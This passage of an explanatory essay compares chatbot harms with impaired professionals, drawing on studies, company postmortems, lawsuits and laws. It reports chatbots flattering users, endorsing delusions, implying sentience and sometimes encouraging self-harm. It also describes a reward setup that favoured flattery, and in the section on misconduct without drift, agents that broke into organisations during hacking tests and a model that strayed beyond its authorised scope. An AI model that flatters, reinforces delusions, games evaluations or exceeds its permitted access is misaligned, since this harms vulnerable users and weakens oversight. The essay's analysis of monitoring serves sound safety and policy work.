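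A complaint gives one side's account and usually quotes the worst messages. The full chat log preserves every message in order, so a court can see whether the replies got worse and what the user had written just before. This makes it better evidence than a sanctioned professional's memory of how tired he was. A court still couldn't tell from the log whether the user would have come to harm without the chatbot.

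### What the companies changed

Soon after its August statement, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, announced that it would end open-ended role play for users under 18.

OpenAI then updated its newer model, GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in the company's tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77 to 91 per cent on suicide and from 50 to 97 per cent on emotional dependence. It also reports OpenAI's claim of over 95 per cent reliability in longer conversations, which depends heavily on the length and difficulty of the test conversations OpenAI chose.

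In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the older model at issue in many of the lawsuits, from its consumer app. Three months later, and nine months after acknowledging the problem with long conversations, it announced further changes to help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

### Chat logs from users who came to harm

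Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. Another AI model labelled each message using 28 categories, such as whether the chatbot endorsed a delusion. The researchers checked 560 of these labels and 78 per cent matched the human majority, so the figures are approximate.

The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of its messages, and implied that it was sentient in 21.2 per cent. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely than usual to do the same within its next three messages.

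The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, but encouraged or assisted it in about 10 per cent. Another 82 messages expressed violent thoughts about other people. The paper gives two different figures, 17 and 33 per cent, for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts.

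On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. Romantic messages may keep people talking, but people inclined to have long conversations may also be more likely to turn romantic.

These users could come to harm without a long conversation. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, although a few extremely long ones raised the average to about 82. Some users came back hundreds of times. One pasted the same message into new chats to bring back a personality the chatbot had adopted earlier, which undid the benefit of starting afresh.

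All 19 people took part because they had been harmed. Without logs from similar users who were not harmed, the study cannot show which of the chatbot's behaviors are dangerous. Clinicians' accounts of therapists in a life crisis also lack such a comparison.

### The same messages with more history

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used logs from 18 such users to test other models. They gave each model part of a real conversation and scored its next reply. By adding more of the earlier conversation while keeping the user's latest message the same, they could separate the effect of the history from that of the message.

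With 350 extra messages of history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. This supports OpenAI's statement about long conversations. But the two rates may not cover quite the same cases, because only messages late in a conversation have 350 others before them.

The extra history also contained more delusions and flattering replies, and a model may simply continue that pattern. After the researchers adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, while the effect on sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero. Longer chats seem to weaken some safeguards more than others.

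Newer models can do much better. When researchers ran both models on the same conversations, 50.3 per cent of GPT-4o's scored replies were delusional, compared with 15.6 per cent of GPT-5.4's. The rate for the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o, was 86.2 per cent, but comparing GPT-5.4 with that figure is less fair. The researchers had picked these conversations because the original replies were bad, so even the same model would tend to look better on a second attempt.

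Progress was uneven across developers. A version of Grok 4.20 gave delusional replies about 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in only 63 per cent of the relevant cases. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5 was much higher, at 91 per cent, but the conversations used here were chosen because they had gone wrong.

### How common such conversations are

Studies of harmed users cannot show how often chatbots behave this way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

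About one in 1,300 of the conversations (0.076 per cent) carried a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a belief in a government plot. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 that carried this risk. In 0.048 per cent of the conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. People seldom recognise that their own beliefs are distorted, so the true rate is probably higher.

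These conversations mostly got worse as they went on. Typically, a user described a suspicion and asked whether it was right, Claude confirmed it, and the user built a larger theory on the answer. Claude rarely invented the false belief. However, when users asked it to make decisions or moral judgements for them, most conversations stayed at about the same level of risk. Agreement seems to accumulate when users treat each reply as evidence for their next claim.

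Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the ratings, which were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of checks. But the scale had only four levels, so a model could meet that standard and still often confuse "moderate" with "severe".

Signs of dependence are far more common on apps designed for companionship. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. In 63.2 per cent, the user showed at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support. Only 12 conversations (10.5 per cent) contained visible evidence of harm.

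These are the user's behaviours, so they do not prove misconduct by the chatbot. A lonely person may seek comfort from a chatbot whose replies are faultless. But a chatbot that discourages such a person from seeing friends is closer to a therapist who encourages a client's dependence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A training change can make a model behave badly from the first message. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

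During one stage of training, the model writes answers to a request, and several "reward signals" score them on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes answers with high scores more likely. The result depends on the weight of each signal.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 5.8. If accuracy and popularity count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7 to 6.5, so a scoring system can reward flattery without anyone intending it to.

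The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier chats also made the sycophancy worse.

Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later called that decision wrong.

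The trial with users was a poor safeguard because, much like the new reward signal, it measured whether people liked the answers. A model that had learnt to please people would therefore pass. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem at Anthropic, where users rated conversations more favourably than average when these carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Clinics that judged therapists only by clients' satisfaction could make the same mistake.

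OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, OpenAI reduced the effect by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The withdrawn update was in use for less than a week, so it probably explains little of the harm in the lawsuits and chat logs. The version OpenAI restored was less sycophantic but still GPT-4o.

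### Three technical faults at Anthropic

A model can also get worse without any change to its training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the infrastructure that runs Claude, all in August and September 2025.

The first was a routing error. On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle very long inputs, and users got worse answers. The error affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. The system tended to send a user's next messages to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly.

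The second fault came from a wrong setting on another group of servers. At each step, a model calculates the probability of every possible next token and picks one of the likelier ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in the context. A few users who asked a question in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.

The third fault arose in the same step. Claude is too large for one chip, so several chips share the work of ranking the tokens. Some calculations used more precise numbers than others, so they could rank different tokens first, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from the list. Engineers had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed another bug, in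 a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact method.

These faults made Claude less competent rather than less ethical, although a wrong word in advice about a medicine could hurt someone. They resemble intoxication more than burnout, because something disrupted a capable system, which recovered once the disruption ended.

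Some users suspected that Claude did worse when demand was high, as a nurse might late in a hard shift. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. How Anthropic distributed traffic did affect quality in August, but only because of the routing error.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. The company blames the delay on noisy tests and says that Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which hid the damage. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

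### Misconduct without drift or faults

AI systems have also overstepped their limits with no sign of drift or technical fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that investigated, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches of three organisations during its own tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The systems in these cases resemble an alert, capable employee who breaks rules to reach a target more than an exhausted one.

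### Comparison with an impaired professional

| | Impaired professional | Long conversation | Faulty update | Technical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | Overwork, illness, addiction or a crisis | Earlier messages influence later replies | A change in training | A change in servers or software |
| Who notices | Colleagues, clients or the professional, if anyone | Perhaps only the user, who may like the replies | Users and the developer, within days in April 2025 | Users first, the developer weeks later |
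| How many people it affects at once | One professional's clients | One user | Potentially every user | Anything from a few users to a large share |
| How it is put right | Rest, treatment or supervision | A new conversation or outside help | The earlier version | A repair |

The greatest difference between an impaired therapist and a faulty AI model is the number of people affected. Therapists become impaired in different ways and at different times, so a worried client can usually get a sound second opinion. After a faulty update, a user who starts a new conversation gets the same faulty model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the April update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 10,000 of them had asked it about a decision as serious as stopping a medicine, 50,000 people could have received flattery instead of caution.

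AI systems can be repaired much faster, however. Restoring the old GPT-4o took a day, whereas rehabilitating an offending therapist takes years. The restored model also behaves as it did before, but nobody can guarantee that a therapist will return to their earlier behavior.

Correcting a chatbot's behavior can hurt users who have grown dependent on it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a user who had relied on one chatbot for over a year. After an update made it more distant, the user grieved as if for a lost companion and stopped using it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user reported a panic attack when the site was down. A developer that corrects an overly warm model therefore needs to prepare its users, much as a clinic would if it suspended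 a therapist whose patients depended on him.

### What a duty to stop when unfit would require

A psychologist's duty to stop practicing when unfit relies on self-diagnosis. A chatbot's assessment of its own replies is unreliable after it has confirmed a delusion for 300 messages, so something outside the conversation has to check them.

To catch problems from updates and technical faults, the developer could run the same test conversations on the live system around the clock and compare the replies with those of a version known to be sound. If the results fell below a set level, the developer would restore the earlier version without waiting for complaints. The tests would have to include long conversations and emotional ones, since short factual questions would not have revealed the flattery.

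To catch drift, a separate system could read the whole conversation rather than just the latest reply. If it found a dangerous pattern, it could pass the user to a fresh copy of the model, with a note about the danger. This seems technically feasible, since Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available models could satisfactorily detect 12 of 14 behaviours linked to overreliance in at least one configuration.

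False alarms would be a serious problem because severe cases are so rare. At the rate in the Claude study, a million conversations would include 760 severe ones. A detector that caught 95 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would raise about 10,700 alarms, of which about 720 would be correct. Ending every flagged conversation would cut off many people who were in no danger, which supports Nguyen and colleagues' recommendation of graduated responses to recurring patterns. A first alarm might bring in only a more careful model, and repeated alarms a human reviewer.

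Developers have voluntarily adopted parts of this. After the April update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when trials with users go well. Anthropic promised to continuously test the quality of its live systems' answers, but this promise doesn't cover how those systems treat vulnerable users. Both companies can change these commitments.

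California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty to stop operating, because it requires providers of "high-risk" systems to correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks its rules. Those duties do not apply yet, and most general chatbots are not classed as high-risk. Neither law specifically requires developers to check whether a chatbot behaves worse as a conversation gets longer.

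Courts could create such a duty if they found that OpenAI was negligent in leaving long conversations unmonitored. So far, one court has issued an order that blocked a single user, which is narrower than a professional's duty to stop because that duty protects all clients. In April 2026 a woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions about her. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).
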